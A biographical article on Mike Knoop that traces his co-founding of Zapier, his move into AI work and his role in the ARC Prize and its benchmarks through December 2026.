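# Mike Knoop: From Zapier Co-Founder to ARC Prize and Ndea

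## Education and the building of Zapier, 2011 to 2022

Mike Knoop is an American software entrepreneur. In 2011 he co-founded Zapier, whose software lets users link web applications without writing code, so that an event in one triggers actions in others. He became the company's president and stepped down in August 2022 to work on AI. In June 2024 he and the AI researcher François Chollet launched the ARC Prize, a public competition for progress on ARC-AGI. Chollet began this series of puzzle tests in 2019 and meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI. In 2025 the two set up a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, and an AI research lab, Ndea.

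A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them.

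Knoop earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at the University of Missouri, in Columbia. CXOTalk's speaker biography, *Mike Knoop, Zapier*, gives his research topic as finite element modelling and optimization. Finite element modelling predicts how an object will bend, heat up or break by dividing it into many small pieces, solving simple equations for each one and combining the results. Knoop went on to graduate study but dropped out to build Zapier. The company dates from 2011, but in a 2019 podcast interview, Y Combinator's *Mike Knoop on Product and Design Processes for Remote Teams*, he recalled still being a full-time graduate student in the first months of 2012. A local press report from the time, Silicon Prairie News' *Columbia, Mo.-born Zapier launches from its new home at Y Combinator*, says he quit a job in May 2012. Both accounts could be right if he had a paid university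 post, though neither source mentions one.

### The founding

In September 2011 two friends in Columbia, Wade Foster and Bryan Helmig, began work on a tool for connecting web applications. They played music together, worked at the same mortgage company and took on freelance web jobs. Foster told Indie Hackers that clients sometimes paid them to record PayPal sales in QuickBooks, an accounting program, or to load sales leads into Salesforce, a customer database. Helmig saw that a ready-made tool could let non-engineers do this themselves.

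Some accounts of the company's origin name Knoop instead of Helmig as Foster's freelance partner. They are probably wrong. Foster named Helmig as the partner to Indie Hackers, to Typeform and in Y Combinator's company profile, *Zapier*. Stronger evidence comes from Knoop, who recalled that he had known Helmig for about a year but first met Foster at Startup Weekend, where the three built their prototype. Foster has also said they first met there, so he and Knoop could not have been sharing clients before then. Foster's accounts vary on a smaller point, the source of the idea. He told SmallBizClub that it came from his own trouble with email software and from requests by customers of Helmig's web apps, and he did not mention freelance clients. In that version too, Knoop joined only after Helmig had the idea.

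Startup Weekend Columbia ran from September 30 to October 2, 2011. Participants pitch ideas, form teams and present a working demonstration on the Sunday night. Knoop came with his own idea but dropped it when he heard Helmig pitch "API mixer". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program can use to request data from another or trigger actions in it. Knoop stayed up all night coding the first front end, the part of the software that users see. The team won the event. In the demonstration, as Knoop recalled it, they asked people in the room to tweet and to pay them through PayPal, and the prototype copied the results into Highrise, customer-tracking software.

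The three then applied to Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor that accepts startups in batches, invests a small sum in each and advises them for three months. It rejected them without an interview. In *3 Dudes from Missouri Built a Product, Found Paying Customers*, Helmig (2012) thought the decision understandable because they had only an idea and 54 hours of work to show.

The founders spent the winter finding out whether anyone would pay. They first made a directory of about 90 web pages for apps that Zapier might connect, each with a place to leave an email address, and the sign-ups helped them choose what to build. They also searched software companies' support forums for people asking for an integration (a link between two programs) and wrote to them offering to build it if they signed up for a paid plan. Knoop remembered the first ten customers paying $100 each, after which the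 founders cut the price to about $5. He estimated that he worked about 40 hours a week on Zapier, on nights and weekends, while also studying. Foster left his job in December 2011 and Helmig left his in April 2012.

By the time the founders applied to Y Combinator again, a few hundred people had paid something for Zapier. Some users worked at companies Y Combinator had funded, and they gave the founders a dozen or more practice interviews. Y Combinator accepted the company in late April, according to *Columbia startup Zapier launches publicly, moves to California*, a report by the public radio station KBIA. Knoop went full-time in May, the three moved to California, and Zapier opened to the public on June 20, 2012, with more than 60 apps and about 1,000 active users.

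### What a Zap does

A Zap is a rule that tells Zapier to do something in one app (the action) when an event happens in another (the trigger). In a post marking its thousandth app, Zapier gave the early example of a PayPal sale that sends a text message. The user connects a PayPal account and a text-message service, picks "new successful sale" as the trigger and "send a message" as the action, and chooses which data to include in the text, such as the amount paid. Zapier then sends a message automatically after each sale. Foster said in 2012 that hiring a developer to build such a connection could cost more than $2,000, and that with Zapier it took five minutes.

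Each added app made the earlier ones more useful. If every app can supply both triggers and actions, n apps allow n × (n − 1) ordered pairings. Three apps give 6 pairings and sixty give 3,540. A sixty-first app adds another 120. The true figures differ because some apps supply only triggers or only actions, and many offer several triggers, but the number of possible Zaps still grows roughly with the square of the number of apps.

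The founders had built the first 50 or 60 connections themselves, but the launch convinced them they could not keep doing so. Knoop recalled that for three days people filled the site's chat window with requests for apps, including some he had never heard of. In August 2012 Zapier opened a free developer platform where any software company could add its own product.

Persuading other companies to build on Zapier's platform was hard, because companies usually build on a platform to reach its customers, and Zapier had few. Knoop said in 2019 that partners joined to keep the customers they already had. A small software firm gets constant requests to connect with other programs and cannot build every connection itself. By building one connection, to Zapier, it got the other 50 or 60 at once, and its support and sales staff could say yes to requests they had been turning down. Those staff then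 sent people to Zapier, which helped it grow. *The Insider's Guide to the New Zapier, now with 250+ Supported Services* (Foster, 2013) announced in December of that year that 141 new services had joined in the platform's first year and a half. Knoop later counted opening the platform among the better decisions of the early years and said the amount of growth it produced had surprised him.

### Money, remote work and growth

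Y Combinator ends each batch with Demo Day, when the startups present to investors. The technology site TechCrunch ranked Zapier among the ten best of the 75 that presented in August 2012, according to Silicon Prairie News' *Prairie Moves* (2012). The founders wanted to raise money quickly and get back to work, and they raised $1.2 million in two and a half weeks. Later accounts put the sum at $1.3 million or $1.4 million. Silicon Prairie News' *Zapier raises $1.2 million seed round, hires first employee* (2012) names the venture firms Bessemer Venture Partners and Draper Fisher Jurvetson among the investors. Speaking for the company in that article, Knoop said that they had built only a small part of the integrations that could exist. The catalogue has grown about 150-fold since the launch, which supports his claim.

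Knoop's expectations about where people would work changed more. In the summer of 2012 the founders were still thinking about a future office in Columbia, where Knoop thought it might be easier to find talent than in California. He was returning there for a year while Foster and Helmig stayed in California, and the first person they wanted to hire, for customer support, lived in Chicago, so they tried working apart. Knoop said some investors turned them away solely because of this, while others invested but kept asking when Zapier would get a proper office. By the time the company had eight or nine people, the founders had decided that working apart was a better way to run it, and no longer just a way to save money and recruit. Knoop said distance forces a company to write down how it makes decisions, which any growing company has to do eventually.

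Zapier became profitable in 2014 and raised no further funding, which left the founders with an unusual degree of control. SalesTechStar's *Zapier Adds Jay Simons To Board Of Directors* reports that the board consisted of Foster, Helmig and Knoop until Jay Simons, a former president of the software company Atlassian, joined.

Outside investors could buy shares only from existing holders. In January 2021, Sequoia Capital and Steadfast did so at a valuation of $5 billion. 20VC's *Scaling Zapier To $140M ARR and a $5Bn Valuation* (2021) gives annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, as $140 million, so the valuation was about 36 times that. Accounts differ on who sold. The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Sequoia had bought from the founders at a valuation above $4 billion. Foster later said that no founder had taken part, and 20VC describes the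 sellers as early investors. Foster was in a position to know, but he was an interested party, and the companies did not publish the terms.

By August 2022 Zapier had 700 employees and more than 5,000 apps, according to *Learnings of a CEO* (Amos, 2022). Zapier now says it has more than 800 people in 40 countries, over 9,000 apps and 3.4 million business customers.

### From engineer to president

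Foster was chief executive throughout, while Knoop's role changed. In his essay *Co-Founder Mindset*, Knoop lists his jobs in order: engineer, platform manager, manager of product and design, chief product officer and president. He argues that a co-founder without a fixed title should find the most important gap in the company, fill it, and hand the work to someone else before moving to the next gap. He admits that he broke this rule by staying too long as chief product officer.

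The available dates support his last point. Knoop was already chief product officer when Zapier had 36 staff and launched multi-step Zaps, in which one trigger can set off a series of actions. The launch followed a year of redesign and an overhaul of the original code, and in Silicon Prairie News' *Zapier gives us what we’ve dreamed of* he called it the most significant upgrade since 2012. He still held the title in March 2019, when the company had just passed 200 people. By then his job had changed. He had to coordinate seven or eight product managers, about as many designers and some 50 engineers, and much of what he talked about that month was how to set goals for teams. Zapier's leadership had tried its system of shared goals for only two quarters before extending it to everyone, and Knoop said they were still learning how to use it.

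Later that year, or soon after, he handed the job to Jonathan Rochelle, who had spent 14 years at Google and was one of the original creators of Google Docs and Sheets (MarTech Series, *Zapier Welcomes Jonathan Rochelle as Chief Product Officer*). Knoop became head of research and development, assigned to work on riskier new products. One that he released was Zappy, a free screenshot tool for Macs.

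Knoop later took back most of what he had handed over to Rochelle, and took on engineering as well. SalesTechStar's *Mike Knoop Named President of Zapier* reports that he became the company's first president, in charge of engineering, product management and design. The announcement is undated but probably comes from 2020 or 2021, since it gives Zapier's app count as 3,000. He planned to hire two vice presidents right away, one for the core product and one for the platform and future products, an arrangement closer to what the essay recommends.

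Knoop's own case shows the limits of the rule as advice for other founders. It depends on someone else staying in one role, as Foster did, so that employees know who decides while the other founder changes roles. It also requires money to hire good successors. In 2012 Zapier had three people and little or no revenue, so Knoop had nobody to hand his work to. The most important gap is also much easier to identify afterwards. In March 2019 Knoop gave no sign of thinking that he had been product chief for too long.

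## From president of Zapier to full-time work on AI, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 Knoop gave up the presidency of Zapier and went back to writing code, this time with language models. He did this three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush into AI.

Knoop had been, in his words, "AI curious" since college, and he gave a company-wide talk on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, after the paper describing it came out. In a July 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he said he thought he had "priced in everything" such models could do until January 2022, when he saw a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose someone asks for the price of three boxes of 12 pencils at 20 cents a pencil. Without intermediate steps, the model must produce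 $7.20 directly. If it first writes that there are 36 pencils, that number becomes part of the text it uses to predict the rest. Knoop was surprised that the technology had been available for over a year and most people had not expected it to reason in this way.

In an earlier interview, This Week in Startups' *Zapier Co-Founder Mike Knoop on category creation, API evolution & AI architecture* (2023), Knoop named a slightly different trigger, the "let's think step by step" paper, and recalled scores on some tests jumping from 30 or 35% to 80 or 90%. He was probably merging two papers. The January paper gave models worked examples to imitate, while the phrase he quoted comes from a paper that appeared in May. Both came out before he changed jobs, so his order of events still holds.

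According to Yang (2024), in *Zapier Co-Founder on AI Agents and the Path to AGI*, he then went to his co-founders and asked Wade Foster to run all of Zapier, because he thought becoming an AI researcher was the most important thing he could do. Bryan Helmig, the chief technology officer, gave up his executive duties at about the same time. Knoop described his new position as individual contributor, meaning someone who manages nobody. Interviewers kept using his old titles, and in June 2023 he corrected one who had introduced him as president, dating the change to July 2022, a month earlier than other accounts do.

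He also gave slightly different reasons in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 he said he had wanted to know whether AI was on the path to AGI, both for Zapier's sake and out of curiosity. In 2023 he put more weight on learning how language models would affect Zapier's business. He also said that year that, until the summer of 2022, he had been 99.9% sure that LLMs were not on the critical path to AGI. Someone that sure would be unlikely to give up a presidency to check, so either the business reason mattered more at the time or the papers had made him less than 99.9% sure.

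### Prototypes and the ChatGPT plugin

For the next six to twelve months Knoop and Helmig spent their days building prototypes. Some let a model explore several lines of thought for half an hour to an hour. Knoop said these demonstrations, in the autumn of 2022, could reach the right answer but probably cost about $1,000 a run. By June 2023 he had lowered his estimate from 99.9% to between 80 and 85%, because he thought falling costs might bring such techniques within reach. He was proved right from late 2024, when AI companies began selling models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

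Other prototypes gave models tools. An LLM's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and by itself it cannot read a user's inbox or send a message. Zapier already had software for thousands of such actions. Knoop was especially interested in ReAct, a technique in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool.

The first obstacle was that models can take in only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at once. In an interview from about the spring of 2023 (Asplund, *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*), Knoop said the Gmail API alone came to 10,000 tokens, more than any off-the-shelf model could accept in November 2022. Much of what Gmail sent back, such as ID numbers and formatting code, was also useless to a language model.

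OpenAI then approached Zapier about plugins, add-ons that would let ChatGPT use outside services. Knoop had known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since Zapier's time at Y Combinator. He and his colleagues turned their prototype into a product, Natural Language Actions, which any developer could use, and Zapier's ChatGPT plugin launched on top of it in March 2023. A request for an email went through these steps:

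1. The user installs the plugin, approves ChatGPT's access to Zapier and selects the actions it may use, such as searching Gmail.
2. The user asks ChatGPT for the latest email from Jan. The model generates an instruction to Zapier in plain English: find the latest email from Jan in the inbox.
3. A second language model, at Zapier, converts that sentence into the fields that Gmail's API requires, such as the sender to search for.
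4. Zapier's ordinary software adds the key that proves the user has granted access to the account, and sends the request to Gmail.
5. Gmail returns the raw data. Zapier keeps the useful fields and cuts the result to 350 tokens or fewer.
6. ChatGPT's model receives the result as more text, from which it generates either an answer for the user or an instruction to another tool.

The two models only produce text, and conventional code carries out the action, so Zapier could limit what the models controlled. To send a Slack message, for example, the software needs the message and a channel name. A user could let the model write the message but fix the channel in advance, so that the model could not pick the wrong one. With Gmail, a user could allow the model to create drafts but not send them. Knoop thought users should set these limits themselves, since they knew how serious a mistake would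 be.

Early testers also worried about privacy. OpenAI had no data privacy agreement at the time, and Knoop said Zapier told OpenAI it could not use the models in a finished product unless OpenAI promised not to train on customers' data. OpenAI made the change.

The plugin attracted many users but had trouble keeping them. Three months after the launch, Knoop said that retention was a problem for plugins generally, and that most people had not yet made ChatGPT itself part of their work. Zapier's and OpenAI's safety checks also overlapped, so users faced an awkward series of confirmations. OpenAI soon moved on from plugins to GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT, and Zapier had to follow.

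Knoop told Asplund that special interfaces for connections like this would probably not last long, because models would eventually operate software as people do, by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Models did learn to do this, but the special interfaces also multiplied. Zapier later built a product on one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

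### A week without ordinary work

In March 2023 the founders declared a "code red" and gave all employees, including non-engineers, a week off their normal jobs to learn to use AI tools. Foster says they did this after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yang links it to the opening of OpenAI's GPT Store, but the store did not open until January 2024, so Foster is almost certainly right. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zapier's AI Revolution* that legal and engineering staff first wrote rules to protect customer data.

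Knoop said that by June, 20% of employees had built AI into a Zapier workflow they used. Foster said the share of staff using AI as an everyday tool rose from about 10% to more than 50% in the weeks and months after the event. The week's effect is hard to isolate because office workers everywhere were trying ChatGPT that spring. But Zapier had already tried gentle encouragement, and Foster thought the order from the top made the difference.

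The internal use of AI that most impressed Knoop was drafting templates, the ready-made Zaps that show customers what they can automate. Zapier wanted about a million more. Each needed an appealing description and an exact match between the data fields of two apps, and a contractor could make about ten a day. In 2023 an employee with a background in freelance writing, who Knoop thought was on the partner marketing team, built a set of Zaps that used OpenAI's models to draft the templates. Contractors then only had to approve or reject the drafts, and output rose to about 1,000 a day per contractor.

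Mistakes did little harm here, because a reviewer could throw away a bad template and the system would generate another. Other departments gained less. Foster said Zapier found it harder than other companies to save work in customer service, possibly because its customers' questions were varied and technical and the company had already automated much of the rest.

### Zapier Central and the problem of trust

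People liked Zapier because software did work for them, which Knoop told Sequoia Capital was "the exact same promise of AI". A Zap does the same thing every time, but it is hard to set up and breaks on unexpected input. A language model accepts instructions in ordinary English and can handle messy text, but its output varies.

In March 2024 the company launched Zapier Central, an attempt to combine them. A user connected some apps to a bot and gave it written rules. In Knoop's example, the bot checks an inbox every hour and sends a summary of any email from the user's boss to Slack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, an interview from July 2024, he described how such a bot fails. It summarizes emails from other people because the user never told it who the boss is. The user adds the boss's address, but a few days later the bot misses a message the boss sent from a personal account,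 so the user adds another rule. Knoop said that letting customers correct their own instructions this way was the only method that had made the bots reliable enough for people to pay for them.

One of Zapier's own AI systems, which chose which Slack channel to post in, put user content into a channel that Zapier shared with a partner company. Staff responded by adding fixed rules that restricted which channels it could use.

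Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. Knoop recalled that in his first experiments, each step might be right 80% of the time, so a chain of several was nearly useless. If steps fail independently and nothing corrects a mistake, five steps at that rate all succeed only about 33% of the time. Even with steps that are 95% reliable, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time, so a bot that ran it every hour would fail nine or ten times a day. To bring the whole task up to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

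Real systems can do better than this if they check their work or ask for help. Zapier tried to make its bots hand unusual cases to a person, but Knoop said they were not good at recognizing those cases. So customers used fully automatic bots only for low-risk jobs such as summarizing their own email. He thought the biggest obstacle to using AI in business was a lack of trust that the software would do the right thing.

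He concluded that the models needed to generalize better. A system that could learn a rule from a few examples and apply it exactly to a new case would not be confused by a boss's second email address. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, was not convinced, because in his experience reliability came from narrowing a task. He also pointed out that a human assistant would make some of the same mistakes, and would need more information, not more intelligence, to avoid them.

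Zapier's customers offer some support for Labenz. In July 2024 Knoop put Zapier's AI use at nearly 10 million tasks a month and suggested it might be the world's largest example of AI working without a person in the loop. Foster said later that year that much of the company's AI use ran through ordinary Zaps rather than Central. Helmig gave an example in Chroma's *Bryan Helmig on building AI at Zapier* (2024). A model makes one narrow judgement, returning "true" if the writer of a message seems to want to buy something, and a fixed rule then sends the message to Slack or to the normal support channel. Knoop was right about what held agents back, but customers got a good deal of value from AI without waiting for a new kind of model.

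Zapier has continued in that direction. Going into 2026, it offered agents, AI steps inside fixed workflows, and a service that lets other companies' models use its connections through MCP. Foster groups these together as "orchestration" in Ballvé's *Wade Foster, co-founder & CEO of Zapier, on AI agent orchestration*.

### From product testing to Chollet's benchmark

Knoop first heard of François Chollet in 2020, when Chollet, then a Google researcher, discussed his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* on a podcast. The paper defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills and introduced the ARC puzzles to measure it. Knoop found the idea interesting but was busy with Zapier.

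Knoop came back to ARC through his work on products. He began studying benchmarks because he needed to know which weaknesses in the models his engineers should work around and which would disappear if Zapier waited for better models. On most benchmarks AI was reaching human scores, and each new generation was getting there faster. He expected ARC to show the same pattern, but scores were still far below human level and progress had slowed. He ran programs from earlier ARC contests and tried connecting the newest language models to them, but got only about 20%.

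By mid-2023 he was already interested in alternatives to LLMs. He told This Week in Startups that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, and that researchers should look for other designs that could also learn from so few. Chollet's benchmark tested for that ability.

Knoop then asked friends and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area whether they had heard of Chollet and ARC. About nine in ten had heard of Chollet, who had a large following on Twitter, but only one or two in ten had heard of ARC, and around half of those were confusing it with another test of the same name. This was an informal poll of his own contacts, but they should have been more likely than most people to know of the benchmark.

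When Knoop first met Chollet in person, in 2024, one of his first questions was why Chollet was so much better known than ARC. Chollet said it was because ARC was hard. Researchers notice a benchmark when someone publishes progress on it, which draws in others. ARC had few such results, so researchers with many other tests to choose from had little reason to pick it. Knoop thought money and publicity could change that, and he pitched Chollet on a much larger prize.

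## Co-founding the ARC Prize and its foundation, 2024 to 2026

Chollet agreed to the larger prize, and in June 2024 he and Knoop announced the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million for open-source progress on ARC-AGI. Knoop had begun recruiting months earlier. Greg Kamradt had heard him speak about Zapier's use of AI. In *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt recalled that Knoop told him "We gotta blow this up" before Kamradt had heard of the benchmark. Kamradt, Knoop, Chollet and a fourth member, Bryan Landers, visited leading university AI programs to publicize the contest.

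### How a puzzle works

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one grid without a partner. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to the last grid. In this small example, made up for illustration, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           New puzzle
Input    Output     Input    Output     Input    Output
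0 2 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 6    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 3    0 0 0      4 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 2 0      0 0 0    0 0 3      0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits at least two rules: the coloured cell moves down two rows, or it drops to the bottom. In Example 2 the cell moves down only one row, so it must be dropping to the bottom. In the new puzzle the 6 therefore falls two rows and the 4 falls one. The bottom row of the answer is 4 0 6, and the rest is empty. The examples included neither of these colours nor a grid with two coloured cells, but most people would apply the rule without hesitating.

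Real puzzles use larger grids and less obvious rules, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. According to The Cognitive Revolution, memorizing answers is useless because every puzzle has a different rule and the organizers keep the test puzzles private.

### The launch and Knoop's argument

Knoop and Chollet put up the money themselves. To win the grand prize, a team had to score at least 85% on the private puzzles and publish its solution. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries had limited computing power and had to work offline, so they could not send the puzzles to ChatGPT or any other commercial model.

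Chollet contributed the benchmark and the theory of intelligence behind it. Knoop did much of the recruiting and publicity, and Kamradt helped lead the first contest.

Knoop explained the reasons for the prize in its launch post, *ARC Prize* (2024). The best system had solved 20% of the puzzles in 2019 and 34% by June 2024, while people scored 85% to 100%. About 300 teams had tried the benchmark the year before. Knoop thought most other tests measured skills a model already had, whereas ARC-AGI measured whether it could acquire new ones. He classed LLMs as a memorization technique. ARC Prize (2024) later went further, stating that progress toward AGI "had stalled" at the time of the launch because every notable system was an LLM built on deep learning alone. Knoop concluded that the field needed new ideas and that they would come faster if researchers shared their work, so the winners had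 to publish.

Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told listeners that he disagreed with Knoop that progress had stalled. The two men were partly measuring different things. LLMs were becoming more useful every few months, as Knoop knew from Zapier, but they had barely improved at puzzles unlike anything in their training data. Knoop's evidence supported the narrower claim that progress on such puzzles had been slow.

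Knoop also thought lawmakers should not write prescriptive rules for AGI until they had evidence of what such systems could do. This fitted his view that LLMs would not become AGI. If he was right, strict laws about LLMs would hinder the open research he wanted and prevent little harm. But his advice assumed there would be time to legislate once lawmakers had the evidence.

### The 2024 contest and o3

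The first contest drew 1,430 teams. The ARChitects won with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not publish its solution, so it could not win.

The contest's breakthrough was test-time training, which lets a system keep learning while it is in use, when an ordinary model has stopped. The system makes many variants of a puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and briefly trains on them before it answers. For the puzzle above, it might practise on dozens of grids in which cells of various colours fall in various directions.

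The best published score rose almost 20 points in six months, after rising 14 points in the previous five years. That supports Knoop's belief that money and attention could speed up research. It fits less well with his description of LLMs, because the ARChitects built their system on an LLM that, with a new training method, could solve many puzzles it had never seen.

On December 20, 2024, two weeks after announcing the winners, the organizers published results for o3, an OpenAI model trained to generate long chains of reasoning before answering. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost roughly $2,000 a puzzle, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a later interview with Knoop. The higher score passed the 85% mark, but OpenAI could not claim the grand prize because o3 was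 neither open-source nor able to run within the contest's limits.

Knoop changed his mind about what these systems could do. In his review of the following year for ARC Prize (2025), he ranked AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs and wrote that they had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He still held that AGI needed new ideas, and he considered o3 an example of one.

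Whether o3 vindicates Knoop depends on how new its central idea was. Chain-of-thought prompting and his own prototypes had already shown in 2022 that models could do better by reasoning before they answered. OpenAI went further by training a model to do this well and using far more computing on each answer. The result was a real advance over the LLMs of early 2024, so Knoop was right that simply making those models bigger would not have been enough. But the work was already under way inside OpenAI when he said progress had stalled, and it owed little to open sharing.

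### The foundation

In January 2025 the founders turned the project into a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize said at the time that the two had been its only funders. McKay (2025), in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*, reported that the foundation would begin raising money that month. Kamradt became president and joined the board, on which Knoop also sits. ARC Prize now gives April 2024 as its founding date, evidently counting from the start of the project.

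Early donors included the economist Tyler Cowen and the software executives Dharmesh Shah and Aaron Levie. ARC Prize later announced donations from AI labs, so the foundation now takes money from companies whose models it tests. Under its rules, donors get no access to private puzzles and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. Three academics review the foundation's methods, though not every result.

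Knoop co-authored the technical reports on the 2024 and 2025 contests. In March 2025, the foundation also published recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan, the federal government's AI strategy.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2025 contest

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 the same month. It kept the coloured grids but chose puzzles that a computer could not easily solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Knoop and his co-authors wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that people with no training could solve every task. The prize for reaching 85% was $700,000.

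In July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025), Knoop still held that AI was limited by ideas, not computing power. Nobody came near 85% in that year's contest. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03% at about 20 cents a puzzle. Outside the contest, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by adding its own software, at about $30 a puzzle.

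Poetiq's software used what Knoop called a refinement loop, which he considered the main advance of 2025. A system proposes a rule, tests it on the examples and uses the errors to propose a better one. In the falling-cell puzzle, a first attempt might be "move down two rows". That rule reproduces Example 1 but puts the cell outside the grid in Example 2, so the system tries "drop to the bottom", which fits both.

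The 2025 results were Knoop's best evidence for open research. NVARC combined an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 method with parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper award in 2025. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 by repeatedly correcting its own answer. It has only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while leading LLMs have many billions.

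Knoop also had new evidence about memorization. The foundation's test prompts for Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. Knoop concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model and that this probably helped its score, though he could not tell how much or whether Google had intended it. Private test puzzles stop a model from memorizing answers, but it can still learn what ARC puzzles tend to look like.

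In the same review, he said he thought reaching grand-prize accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 was mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still required new science. He expected a steady run of exciting results over the next 12 to 24 months, including new scientific knowledge. But he considered machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction.

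### ARC-AGI-3 and the argument over harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions but gets no rules or stated goal. A player might have to discover by experiment that touching a blue tile opens a door and that going through the door finishes the level. The score compares how many actions an AI takes on each level with how many first-time human players take. To get 100%, the AI must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

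Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By then the foundation regarded both earlier versions as saturated. Knoop told TBPN that each had given an early sign of an important change: scores rose on ARC-AGI-1 when reasoning models arrived, and on ARC-AGI-2 when models became good at long coding tasks. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to show when AI could work in unfamiliar, open-ended settings. On its home page that month, the foundation still said that scaling alone would not produce general intelligence.

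In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Defenders of the benchmark saw this as a corrective to excitement about AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous for a model so good at mathematics and programming.

OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains during a test. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes between moves, but discards the reasoning that led to them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol did far better with two settings that OpenAI offers to developers. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in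 which no leading model had got past the first.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two setups. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Kamradt reported 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that used OpenAI's memory features. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model did not have to redo earlier work. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy.

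The foundation reports both results because the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while a provider adapter measures what a model can do with the memory system its maker designed for it. The scores below come from the foundation's tests, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those for December's models.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
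|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, corrected the comparison, which her own publication had also printed. She noted that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its score at maximum reasoning with the standard harness.

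Her headline overstates the point, because the adapter only helps a model remember and use its own work. Sol had similar help in July, and tripling its official score gives about 23% on the semi-private games used for the leaderboard, or 40% on the public ones. Astra was a much better player under either harness. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

A more elaborate harness can make up for a weaker model, at least on public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, though the researchers reran the games where it did badly and kept the better score. Their harness gave the model a method for solving the games, while OpenAI's settings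 only improved its memory. OpenAI's objection was therefore fair for judging a model someone might use, but comparing companies still requires a common harness.

The speed of these gains is a problem for Knoop's position on regulation. With the standard harness, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March to 62.7% in early September. The benchmark provided the evidence he wanted lawmakers to wait for, but few legislatures could have passed a law in that time.

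### The results of December 2026

On December 4 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI grand prize, while Faisal says the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Chen won about $450,000 in all, including prize money for papers.

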